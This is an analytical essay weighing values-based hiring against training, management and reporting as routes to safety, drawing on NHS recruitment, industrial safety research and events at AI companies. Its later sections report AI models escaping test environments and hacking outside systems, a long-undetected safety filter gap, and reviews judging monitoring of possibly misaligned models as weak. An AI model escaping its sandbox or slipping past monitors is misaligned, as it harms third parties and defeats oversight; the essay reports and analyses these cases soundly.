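Turning away good engineers makes sense only if the people hired instead work more safely. The closest large-scale trial is in England's National Health Service (NHS), which employs more than a million people and has spent years choosing students and staff for their values.

### The health service after Mid Staffordshire

Concerns about poor care and high death rates at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, emerged in the late 2000s. Sir Robert Francis chaired two inquiries. *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors* summarises his 2010 report, which blamed both the staff and the organisation. Staff had accepted poor care and condoned bad behaviour by colleagues, and some of their treatment of elderly patients amounted to abuse. Francis also described bullying, low morale, a lack of candour and priorities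 driven by targets. According to *Openness in the NHS*, an analysis of staff and patient surveys, many employees had known about the problems before they became widely known.

In 2014, the year after Francis's second report came out, the government told Health Education England, the body then responsible for training health workers, to improve the values of NHS staff, and the agency introduced *values-based recruitment*. Its *Values Based Recruitment* defines this as attracting and selecting people whose own values and behaviour match those in the NHS Constitution. The agency lists six such values, including compassion, respect and dignity, and commitment to quality of care. These mostly concern how a person treats patients, so the NHS was testing for something closer to good conduct than to an interest in medicine's effects on society.

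Universities had to recruit this way for NHS-funded courses, but hospitals could choose whether to. Independent Nurse's *Students to be assessed for right values* reported that applicants to nursing and other healthcare courses had to attend face-to-face interviews. In England they also needed experience of care work before they started, according to *Challenging nurse student selection policy*. Methods otherwise varied widely. Some universities used multiple mini-interviews, in which candidates move between short interviews with different assessors, and one hospital based its interviews on candidates' strengths.

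*Values Based Recruitment* (Spilsbury, Thompson and colleagues, 2022) reports the main evaluation, which ran from 2015 to 2020. The researchers studied two universities and two NHS organisations closely, surveyed universities across the country and analysed national student records. They found that almost every candidate passed, which could mean that nearly everyone who applies to be a nurse has the right values, or that interviewers can't tell who lacks them. They found no evidence that the interviews could separate candidates with the right values from those without, and suspected that the methods were not sensitive enough.

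A test that nearly everyone passes can't change a workforce much. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants lack the right values and interviewers reject two people. Even if both are among those 10, the share who lack the right values falls only from 10 per cent of applicants to about 8 per cent of those who pass.

Anthropic's recruiters say that most candidates fail at the values session, so the NHS result is weak evidence about strict values screening. It is more relevant to what can happen as a company grows. Interviewers who need to fill hundreds of places may find it awkward to tell a pleasant, qualified person that she has the wrong values, and a strict requirement can become a formality.

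Spilsbury and colleagues also looked for changes in who joined healthcare courses and who stayed on them, and found no significant change after values-based recruitment began. The biggest changes came when the government abolished bursaries for student nurses. Applications to nursing courses fell, and a larger share of them came from 18- and 19-year-olds.

The evaluation did not establish that values-based recruitment had any effect on the quality of care. Hospitals had introduced several workforce policies at once, and the researchers lacked the outcome data needed to separate their effects. The policy may still have protected some patients. But its designers had expected it to improve care by bringing in people whose values fitted the NHS better, and after five years of research Spilsbury and colleagues could not support even the claim that it brought in such people.

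The researchers did find some benefits. Staff thought the policy made interviews more structured and open, and put more emphasis on patients. Applicants also learned from it what the NHS expected, so those who disliked that could go elsewhere.

People who took part in the evaluation thought that workplaces shaped values more than recruitment did, and students said the same about their ward placements. In *Exploring nurses' experiences of value congruence and the perceived relationship with wellbeing*, nurses told interviewers that their personal values matched those of their profession, but that they often could not act on them and thought their supervisors held different ones. The nurses linked this mismatch to worse care and safety. Interviews like these can't show how often the mismatch harmed patients, but a company could face a similar problem if it hired the right people and then gave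 them too little time or the wrong managers.

### Personality, knowledge and climate

Industrial safety researchers have measured far more than the NHS evaluators could. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of workers in places such as chemical plants, hospitals, mines and oil platforms. It separated safe behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment and reporting hazards, from accidents and injuries, which also depend on luck.

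Safety knowledge means knowing how to do the job safely, such as how to handle a dangerous chemical. Safety motivation is how much a worker values behaving safely and how willing she is to make an effort to do so. It is the closest measure in this research to the care that supporters of the impact criterion want from engineers.

| What researchers measured | Correlation with safe behaviour | Correlation with accidents and injuries |
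|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | 0.61 | −0.11, possibly due to chance |
| Safety motivation | 0.57 | −0.20, from two studies |
| Conscientiousness | 0.18 | −0.26 |
| Willingness to take risks | −0.28 | 0.20, possibly due to chance |
| Safety climate, as one worker sees it | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Safety climate, as a whole group sees it | 0.51 | −0.39 |
| Leadership | 0.31 | −0.16 |

If both measures follow a bell curve, about 71 of every 100 workers in the top half for safety knowledge will also be in the top half for safe behaviour. For conscientiousness, a personality trait that includes being dependable and striving for goals, the figure is 56.

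The results for accidents are less consistent. Conscientiousness predicts accidents better than an individual worker's view of the safety climate does, which is some support for choosing staff by character, although the result rests on only four studies and 852 people. The safety climate of a whole group has the strongest correlation in the last column, at 0.39 compared with 0.26 for conscientiousness. Part of that difference is statistical, because averaging over a group cancels out much of the luck in who gets hurt, so the two figures don't show that climate matters 50% more than character.

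*A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord, 2015) found that agreeable and conscientious people behaved more safely, while extraverted and neurotic people behaved less safely. Agreeableness mattered most, and altruism, one part of agreeableness, also had a meaningful link with safe behaviour. Safety climate accounted for most of the variation in safe behaviour that the researchers could explain, but personality added a substantial amount of its own.

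These results partly support each side of the argument. Altruism resembles the wish to help others that Daniela Amodei says Anthropic looks for, so there is some evidence that people with that wish take more care. But openness to experience, the trait closest to curiosity, had no link with safe behaviour. Agreeable people tend to cooperate and avoid quarrels, which helps when safety means following a good procedure, but an AI company may also need someone willing to tell a popular manager that a launch has to wait.

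Christian and colleagues separated required behaviour, such as wearing a helmet, from voluntary behaviour. A worker's view of the safety climate correlated 0.48 with required behaviour and 0.59 with voluntary behaviour. For leadership, the figures were 0.24 and 0.35. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance, but both correlations were higher for voluntary behaviour. If anything, managers seem to influence voluntary behaviour more than they influence obedience to rules. The case for an impact criterion relies on voluntary acts, such as spending an afternoon on two odd test results that nobody else will see.

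Hiring may also shape a team's climate. Xu (2019) describes research proposing that the mix of personalities in a group affects the climate that develops. If so, hiring ten careful people might change what a careless team considers normal, though hiring one would make little difference. Supporters could use this to defend screening every technical hire, because the benefit would depend on hiring many careful people.

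### Which comes first

Suppose a survey finds that engineers who say they care about safety also test their work more thoroughly. Caring may make them thorough. Or their manager may give them time to test, and they may have come to value what they do every day. They may also have described themselves favourably, since the survey asked them about both their concern for safety and their testing. In the individual-level studies of safety climate that Christian and colleagues combined, 92 per cent of the measures of behaviour and accidents came from workers' own reports.

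Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workers over time. Reverse causation is less of a concern for personality, because an accident is unlikely to make an adult less conscientious. But a third factor could still explain the link between personality and injuries. For example, if foremen give dependable workers the safest machines, those workers will have fewer injuries however they behave.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) examined whether a poor safety climate comes before injuries or after them. When researchers measured a group's climate and then counted later injuries, the average correlation was −0.24. When they counted injuries first and then measured the climate, it was −0.29. Workers who have seen colleagues get hurt apparently conclude that their employer doesn't value safety. Most writers had treated both kinds of study as evidence that a good climate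 prevents injuries, though the second kind is closer to evidence that injuries worsen the climate.

The difference between the two figures is too small to show that one direction matters more. Even if one thing happens before another, that doesn't prove it was the cause. A factory with a dangerous old press will have injuries this year, then low morale and more injuries next year, and improving morale won't make the press safer.

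The problem is worse for safety motivation, the measure closest to caring. Researchers usually ask about it after people have started work, and it correlates 0.46 with how those people see the safety climate, so some of the motivation may come from the workplace. Safety motivation also correlates 0.57 with safe behaviour, but that does not mean an employer could get the same benefit by asking applicants how much they care.

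### Engineers and the public

Engineers may arrive at their first job less interested in public welfare than they were at 18. For *Trained to Disengage?* (2010), the sociologist Erin Cech followed 245 engineering students who entered four American colleges in 2003, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students rated how much certain kinds of understanding and responsibility mattered for a successful career, on a scale from 1 to 5. Between the first and third years, the average rating fell from 4.39 to 3.94 for understanding the consequences of technology, and from 4.28 to 3.55 for understanding how people use machines. The average for professional and ethical responsibilities fell less, from 4.31 to 4.19.

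The students' personal values changed less. On a four-point scale that covered improving society, helping people in need, being active in the community and promoting racial understanding, the average fell from 2.90 in the first year to 2.72 in the fourth. Most of the students still thought these things mattered, but they had lost a more specific belief that an engineer needs to understand how technology affects people.

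Students who thought their programme put little emphasis on ethics, policy and the humanities lost more interest, and Cech concludes that the teaching caused this. The evidence for causation is weaker than Cech claims. The students chose their own colleges and judged the emphasis themselves, and these models explained only about 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in how much students changed. The study also did not compare them with history or biology students, who may lose some idealism too.

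In a 2014 article on the same research, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, Cech argues that interest in public welfare may decline as engineers train. According to a summary by UNC Charlotte, that interest does not return among those who take engineering jobs.

If few graduates still care how people use machines, and work doesn't revive their interest, an AI company has more reason to look for the exceptions when it hires. But if four years in one environment can wear that interest down, four years at the company can too. A recruit who passes a culture interview in her first month might fail the same interview in her third year, and a company that screens people only once would miss the change.

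Reminding engineers of their duties doesn't seem to help much. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computing, but those participants' answers did not differ significantly from the others'.

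The study could have missed a small effect. An experiment with 168 people in two equal groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations, and could easily miss one half that size. People also risk nothing when they answer written scenarios, so if the code can't change what they say they would do, it seems unlikely to change what they do when a manager is waiting.

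In the same experiment, participants who knew a news story about a particular unethical practice were less likely to say that they would engage in it, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises software research. The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may have cared more to begin with. Still, the result gives some support for teaching new engineers about real harms, perhaps with the story of an AI system that wrongly cut off people's benefits.

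### Selection compared with its alternatives

Christian and colleagues fitted a model that allows a rough comparison. In it, conscientiousness and safety climate affect workers' knowledge and motivation, which affect how safely they behave, and their behaviour affects how many accidents they have. Workers who score one standard deviation higher on safety motivation score 0.52 standard deviations higher on safe behaviour, on average. The corresponding figures are 0.41 for knowledge, 0.33 for climate and 0.09 for conscientiousness.

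If an employer could measure a trait perfectly and rejected the lower half of its applicants, its hires would average 0.8 standard deviations above the applicant pool on that trait. Selecting this way for conscientiousness would increase safe behaviour by only about 0.07 standard deviations (0.8 × 0.09), compared with 0.42 for safety motivation.

Interviewers measure motivation imperfectly. In Cable and Judge's study, recruiters' impressions of applicants' values correlated only 0.25 with the applicants' own answers. If a company's interviewers were equally accurate, the gain from selecting for motivation would fall from 0.42 to about 0.10. The company could get the same gain by raising its engineers' safety knowledge by a quarter of a standard deviation, or by improving its safety climate by about a third of a standard deviation.

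This comparison treats every correlation as a cause, so the numbers are only a guide. It also assumes that motivation at the interview lasts.

A company can check whether training worked by asking engineers afterwards to find the flaw in a safety test. Training also reaches the people who already work there. Its weakness is that safety knowledge has no reliable link with accidents (last column of the table), although only three studies with 461 people measured this. Engineers who know the right thing to do may also fail to do it when they are tired or in a hurry to finish.

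The evidence is somewhat better for managers. Beus, Payne and colleagues found that workers' belief that management was committed to safety was the most robust predictor of later injuries among the parts of safety climate they examined. The correlation was −0.30 across ten studies of 431 groups, and it was the only one that held consistently across workplaces. If the relationship is causal, a company that wants to select for concern about safety would gain most by doing so when it promotes people. It could also judge them on years of conduct, which is far better evidence than a 45-minute interview.

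Protecting people who report problems addresses the failure at Stafford most directly, because many staff there already knew what was wrong. Beus, Payne and colleagues cite an American government audit suggesting that as many as two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. In the three studies that asked workers about safety reporting, groups that rated it well had fewer injuries later, with a correlation of −0.30. Three studies are too few to settle the matter, and the groups with good reporting may also have had good managers.

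Better reporting can also make a company look worse. If a factory has 30 accidents a year and workers report a third of them, it records 10. If it then cuts accidents to 20 and persuades workers to report two-thirds of them, it records about 13. A chief executive who judges managers by recorded accidents would punish the one who made the factory safer.

Authority to stop work is the hardest alternative to assess, because neither Christian and colleagues nor Beus, Payne and colleagues estimate its effect separately. It would let an engineer pause a training run at night when the numbers look wrong, without first finding a senior manager who agrees. The case for it is strong where minutes matter. But an engineer who doesn't care what the model does, or who expects her colleagues to resent the delay, may not use it. Selection and its alternatives therefore depend on each other, because hiring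 people who care and giving people the power to act each do little good alone.

An employer with limited time and money would still have reason to start with managers, training and reporting. Changes there affect everyone at the company from the first day, while a change in hiring affects only new recruits. They also don't require the employer to turn away skilled candidates.

### What carries over to AI research

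Careless factory workers often hurt themselves, so they have a selfish reason to be careful and mostly will be once they know how to avoid injury. An engineer who skips a safety test on an AI model puts strangers at risk rather than herself. Safety knowledge may therefore achieve less at an AI company than in a chemical plant, and concern for other people may matter more. This is the best reason to think that industrial research underestimates the value of an impact criterion. Nursing is closer to AI work in this respect, because the harm falls on patients, but the NHS evaluation could not measure that harm.

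Injuries are also frequent enough to count, whereas serious harm from AI might come from one team in a hundred, years later, after three other teams have changed the same model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team hired for its concern has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious incident in any year and an ordinary team has a 2 per cent chance. After five years, 95 per cent of the concerned teams and 90 per cent of the ordinary ones would have a clean record. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 2,300 years of records from each kind of team, or 23 years of records from 100 teams of each kind.

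Beus, Payne and colleagues found that safety climate surveys predicted injuries less well the longer researchers went on counting them after the survey. New equipment, managers and colleagues had probably changed the workplace in the meantime. AI companies change faster than most factories, so an interview score from 2024 may be a poor predictor of who causes an incident in 2028.

Safety researchers can partly make up for the shortage of accidents by studying smaller ones. Christian and colleagues recommend counting *microaccidents*, which need no more than basic first aid, because they happen more often than serious injuries. An AI company could count how often engineers rerun a failed test without finding out why it failed, or how many days pass before someone reports a fault in the monitoring software. Within a year or two, it could check interview scores against these counts. The assumption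 that small lapses lead to large disasters would still need checking, since an engineer who is careless about paperwork may be the one who notices deceptive behavior in a model.

Research on safety climate has found that workers rate their employer's safety lower after they see injuries, which gives careless factories some warning. If an AI system causes harm elsewhere and nobody traces it back, the engineers who built it get no such warning. They could go on rating their company's safety highly in surveys for years, and go on thinking well of the interviews that selected them.

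## What has happened inside AI companies

Serious accidents are too rare to use for comparing AI companies, but employees have several times had to decide whether to back their leaders, protest or leave. Most of the well-documented cases are from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies want recruits who share their missions, but only Anthropic is known to hold a separate interview about values, so readers may be inclined to compare the two.

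### The letter for Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity, so it had the legal power to put safety ahead of investors. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned and the directors resigned, and more than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

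In the letter, the staff accused the directors of lacking competence, judgement and care for the company's mission. They also objected that, according to them, the directors had said destroying the company would be consistent with that mission. The remark could be literally true of a non-profit meant to protect humanity from dangerous AI, but the signatories apparently took it as a sign that the board had lost its way.

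They had other reasons to sign. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. According to the letter, Microsoft had jobs for all of them, so threatening to leave carried little risk. Each new signature also put pressure on those who had not yet signed, because staying could mean working at a company that hundreds of their colleagues had left. Even Ilya Sutskever, a director who had supported the dismissal, signed the letter and said he regretted his part in it.

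The episode strongly supports one premise of Karnofsky's case for screening, that leaders find it very hard to carry out a decision their staff reject. It is much weaker evidence about whether staff would accept a loss for the sake of safety, because nobody had clearly asked them to. The staff also signed before two accounts of the dismissal were available. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

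The company had tied pay to its charter, yet few employees waited to hear the board's reasons. Critics who think companies select for agreement can fairly ask why. But engineers hired purely for skill would have had the same shares and the same offer from Microsoft, and might have signed just as quickly.

### Researchers who left OpenAI

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the seven former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some former employees told Nolan that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also contributed.

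Amodei's safety team had some influence at OpenAI before it left. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a long article in *The Information*, recounts that before OpenAI began training GPT-3, the team feared the model might reach human-level ability. Their concern reportedly delayed a $1 billion investment by Microsoft for months. Microsoft still invested and OpenAI still trained the model, which came nowhere near human-level ability.

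In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety culture had become a lower priority than products. OpenAI dissolved the team and gave its work to other groups, and Leike joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI's board also formed a new safety committee, which at first included Altman.

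One resignation that spring did change a policy. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the news site *Vox* reported on these agreements in May, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it would not take back anyone's shares. Kokotajlo acted well under pressure, but he did so by leaving and talking to the public, and his departure did not persuade OpenAI to change how it built its models.

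In a 2025 comment on Kovařík's essay about responsible employees in harmful companies, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao described why people who worry about human extinction are scarce at OpenAI. He wrote that many of them refuse to join. Those who join and care a great deal often become very stressed and leave largely for that reason, he said, while most of the others who leave do so because they feel sidelined or unhappy.

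Gao could think of only one person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such worries, and Gao called the circumstances complicated. Aschenbrenner said a memo he sent to the board about poor security was a major reason OpenAI fired him in 2024. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his firing.

A reader replied that a company in effect filters out worried people if it discourages them from applying and then sidelines those who join anyway. Gao thought this was less deliberate. He thought most people anywhere treat their job as just a job and have no strong beliefs about where their work is leading. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and he thought its culture would inevitably split as recruits from Google and Amazon brought their old habits and grouped together.

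Arithmetic supports him, because if a company doubles every year and nobody leaves, people who joined in the past two years make up three-quarters of its staff. At Anthropic, at least 82 per cent of employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. Supporters of the impact criterion can argue that a company growing this fast has to hire people who already care about AI's effects on society, because it has too few longer-serving employees to teach everyone else. Gao's comments also include the main objection, that insisting on the criterion makes hiring far harder.

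He is one employee describing his own company, and he gives no figures for how many people left or why. His account is valuable because he still worked there and admitted things that did not flatter his employer. It also suggests that selecting for concern in interviews is not enough. If concerned people leave because managers ignore their work, hiring more of them will mostly lead to more departures.

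### Swallowed doubts at Anthropic

Ivan Vendrov worked in a junior role at Anthropic when its office held about forty people. His *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) covers October 2022 to May 2023. At lunch one day, somebody remarked that they were all there because they worried about AI destroying humanity. A teammate of Vendrov's disagreed, saying that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, people changed the subject.

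That teammate had probably passed a culture interview. *The Washington Post* found an archived copy of Anthropic's careers page from May 2022. The page and former employees' accounts show that the company was already giving the interview, even to candidates for back-office jobs (Slashdot reproduces the passage). Most early employees also came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. So even when Anthropic was tiny and could choose from people it largely knew, its staff had not all come for the same reason. That somebody was willing to say so is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about conformity.

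When Vendrov was considering the job, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the founders had. He agreed, though he wasn't sure whether the job offer depended on his answer. If this was a test, faking an answer would cost more money than faking one to a question about feelings, at least for a candidate who intended to keep the promise.

His own doubts began within weeks. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic could use AI to do good, but found his colleagues had already made most of the decisions. The company was pursuing uses such as automating customer support to earn revenue, raise more money, train bigger models and do more research. He also could not see how its methods for making chatbots helpful and harmless would work on much more powerful systems.

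Vendrov thought his colleagues were brilliant and found the leaders very responsive to criticism. But he could not win any of the arguments, and he knew from earlier research that he was too fond of his own grand theories. He decided to be more open-minded and suppressed his doubts. When he complained to his manager that he was not getting to work on the projects he believed in, the manager suggested working longer hours to fit them in as well.

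Vendrov was hired and spoke up, then deferred to people he considered cleverer than himself. His story adds deference to the argument that companies select for agreement, which usually supposes that doubters fail the interview or keep quiet out of fear. Anthropic's leaders say they want humility and a willingness to change one's mind, but these qualities can lead an engineer who has noticed something wrong and can't yet prove it to stay silent. Vendrov may also have been mistaken about the strategy, in which case it was right that his colleagues prevailed. He warns that he is recalling emotionally intense moments years later and has very little idea what Anthropic is like now.

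*The Washington Post* asked more than a dozen people about the company's culture for its November 2026 article. It found that staff treated several beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. The first belief matters most for safety, because someone who thinks superhuman AI is inevitable will tend to ask who should build it and how, and has little reason to ask whether anyone should build it.

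The newspaper traces these beliefs to Amodei's essays, his long internal memos and the talks he gives to the whole company twice a month, which staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". If the newspaper is right, Anthropic's employees would probably come to think somewhat alike even if the company had hired them at random. The article doesn't show how much they already agreed when they joined.

Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Some employees, including Zarkesh and Coxon, have left and criticised it publicly. Coxon resigned in September and, on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. They demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves.

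Supporters can point to both people who resigned as employees who passed the screening and later acted on their principles. Neither resignation visibly changed Anthropic's plans. In New York that same day, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. He had published an essay on slowing the industry down in the month Coxon resigned, so it is hard to say whether staff pressure contributed to the promise.

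### Refusing the US military's terms

In 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, keeping its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost government contracts as a result. This looks like the kind of sacrifice that hiring researchers for their concern about society should make easier, but there is little evidence that staff influenced the decision.

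Investors complained that Amodei would not listen even to experienced figures in the technology industry, according to 凤凰网, and gave the conflict with the Pentagon as an example. One called him more a religious leader than a chief executive. These investors disagreed with him about how to run the company, and their complaints concern advice from outsiders, but they suggest that the decision came from the top. Amodei may also have known that many of his engineers would have been furious if he had given in. That could have influenced his decision without anybody writing a letter, but there seems to be no public evidence that it did.

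Google employees influenced the company's Pentagon contract by protesting, but Google fired 28 people after a later protest about Israel. The two protests differed in their methods as well as their subjects, but the contrast suggests that how much employees can achieve depends heavily on how managers respond.

In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a less flattering article for the business newsletter Stratechery, Thompson (2026) argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the US government. On this view, the confidence that led Anthropic to turn down the Pentagon could also lead it to race its competitors.

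Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but all four gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had asked a panel of experts to grade the companies. The panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Anthropic screens every recruit for values, but it still moved in the same direction as its rivals, although it kept some limits and lost business as a result.

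### Failures that nobody noticed

In 2026, models from at least four AI companies got out of tests and into outside computer systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed such cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases involving Claude models. In each, testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

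The way Anthropic found the incidents reveals more about its staff than the mistake itself does. The company first searched about 141,000 test records and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, staff came across records the search had missed and discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January. They then searched about 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of these, about 2 per cent, for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases as serious.

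Supporters of the impact criterion can credit Anthropic with searching hard for its own failures and publishing what it found. But they expect engineers who care about AI's effects to notice warning signs early, and here nobody noticed for about seven months. The fourth case was discovered because an outside organisation was about to see the records, which supports the argument for relying on independent checks.

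*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's own assessment, describes a gap in one of Anthropic's automated filters that went unnoticed for eleven months. The gap led Anthropic to revise its estimate of the risk that its models would help somebody make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Thousands of people who had presumably passed a culture interview worked there during those months. We don't know whether engineers hired only for skill would have found the gap sooner, or never.

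METR reviewed part of the same assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its reasons include that the models probably could not do much harm in secret, that they were very unlikely to have severe hidden flaws, and that the company's safeguards would probably catch them if they did.

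In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

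Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but asked only for small changes, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not alter their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second and much better informed assessment, followed in November and examined the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

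If the risk has been low mainly because the models could not do much, we can learn little about a company's staff from its record so far, because even careless engineers would have avoided a catastrophe. The difference supporters expect should appear only when models are powerful enough for a skipped test to matter, and by then a company would have little time to change how it hires.

### Doubts about unreleased models

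Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources in November for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. People with direct knowledge of the models feared those executives would choose profit over safety.

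The doubts that Anthropic employees expressed to a reporter count against the simplest version of the charge that the company hires for agreement, since people chosen for their faith in the company would not have expressed them. But the same doubts have arisen at OpenAI, which is not known to hold a culture interview. Perhaps both companies attract people who worry, or perhaps anyone who watches a model evade its controls becomes worried, whatever they said when they applied. If the second explanation is right, working at an AI company can produce the concern that interviewers look for, at least among employees close enough to see the evidence.

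Sources who talk to a journalist are probably more worried than their colleagues, and "many" could mean 50 people or 2,000. Most have so far only debated inside their companies and spoken anonymously. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told her it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company attributed these steps to pressure from staff.

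### Grades from outside

The obvious way to compare companies would be a safety climate survey, in which engineers at each one anonymously answer the same question about whether their managers would welcome bad news about a launch. Hospitals and factories have run such surveys for decades, but no AI company appears to have published one.

For the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using documents published up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). On a scale where an A is 4 and an F is 0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and DeepMind 2.01. These scores do not certify how safely a company's models perform in use, according to eWeek's *No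 Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

Anthropic led in five of the six subject areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment. No company got more than a C− on preparations for catastrophe. The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some of the companies now say their decision would depend on what competitors do. Hiring engineers who would accept a pause is of little use if the company has withdrawn its promise to pause.

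Most of the Future of Life Institute's index is about policies and publications, which a few managers can write without help from engineers, but parts of it concern what happens to people who object. The institute found Meta's whistleblowing rules reasonable, but thought the company undermined them by enforcing an agreement not to criticise it and by suppressing dissent in other ways. At OpenAI, leaders can override the internal group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could halt a release if executives wanted to go ahead. An engineer with excellent values could find it hard to stop anything at these companies.

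### Comparing the companies

Anthropic is the only one of the nine companies known to give every candidate a culture interview, and it came first in the index. If the interview made no difference and the order were random, Anthropic would still come first one time in nine. Researchers usually want the probability of such a chance result to be below one in twenty. If only one company screened this way and it ranked first, the index would have to cover more than twenty companies to meet that standard.

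The order isn't random either. People who had left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, and they set up a safety team before they had a product. Such founders would probably write more careful policies however they chose their engineers. Google DeepMind belongs to one of the largest companies in the world, OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Anthropic sold its first shares to the public only in November 2026. The companies also sell different things to different customers, so their incentives to hurry differ.

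The companies' records are also not independent, because people move between them. Suppose two companies each have 500 engineers, of whom 50 care a great deal about safety. If 20 of those 50 leave the first company for the second, and 20 indifferent engineers go the other way, the share who care falls to 6 per cent at the first and rises to 14 per cent at the second. The second company now appears to be more than twice as good at finding people who care, but the industry employs as many of them as before. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is an example of such a transfer.

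Companies also disclose different amounts, which makes them harder still to compare. Much of the evidence against Anthropic comes from its own disclosures. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reviews a series of lapses that the company disclosed in August, including a time when AI agents had access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring them. Anthropic's count of incidents during tests rose from three to four because it searched more records. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report, so outsiders who compare published failures may end up punishing the companies that are most honest about them.

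Supporters of the impact criterion can fairly claim that some people with strong convictions have made sacrifices that most employees would not. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign changed the terms on which hundreds of others could speak. Supporters can also claim that the company known for screening gets the best grades from outside experts, provided they admit that its lead of 0.38 points over OpenAI proves little about its interviews.

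People who favor hiring on skill and conduct can point out that companies with different ways of hiring failed in much the same ways. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all got out of their tests, and all four companies weakened their promises to pause. At OpenAI, researchers who cared intensely about safety could not get the computing power the company had promised them, so their good values did not make up for their lack of authority. These cases don't show that values make no difference, since nobody knows what the same companies would have done with staff who cared less.

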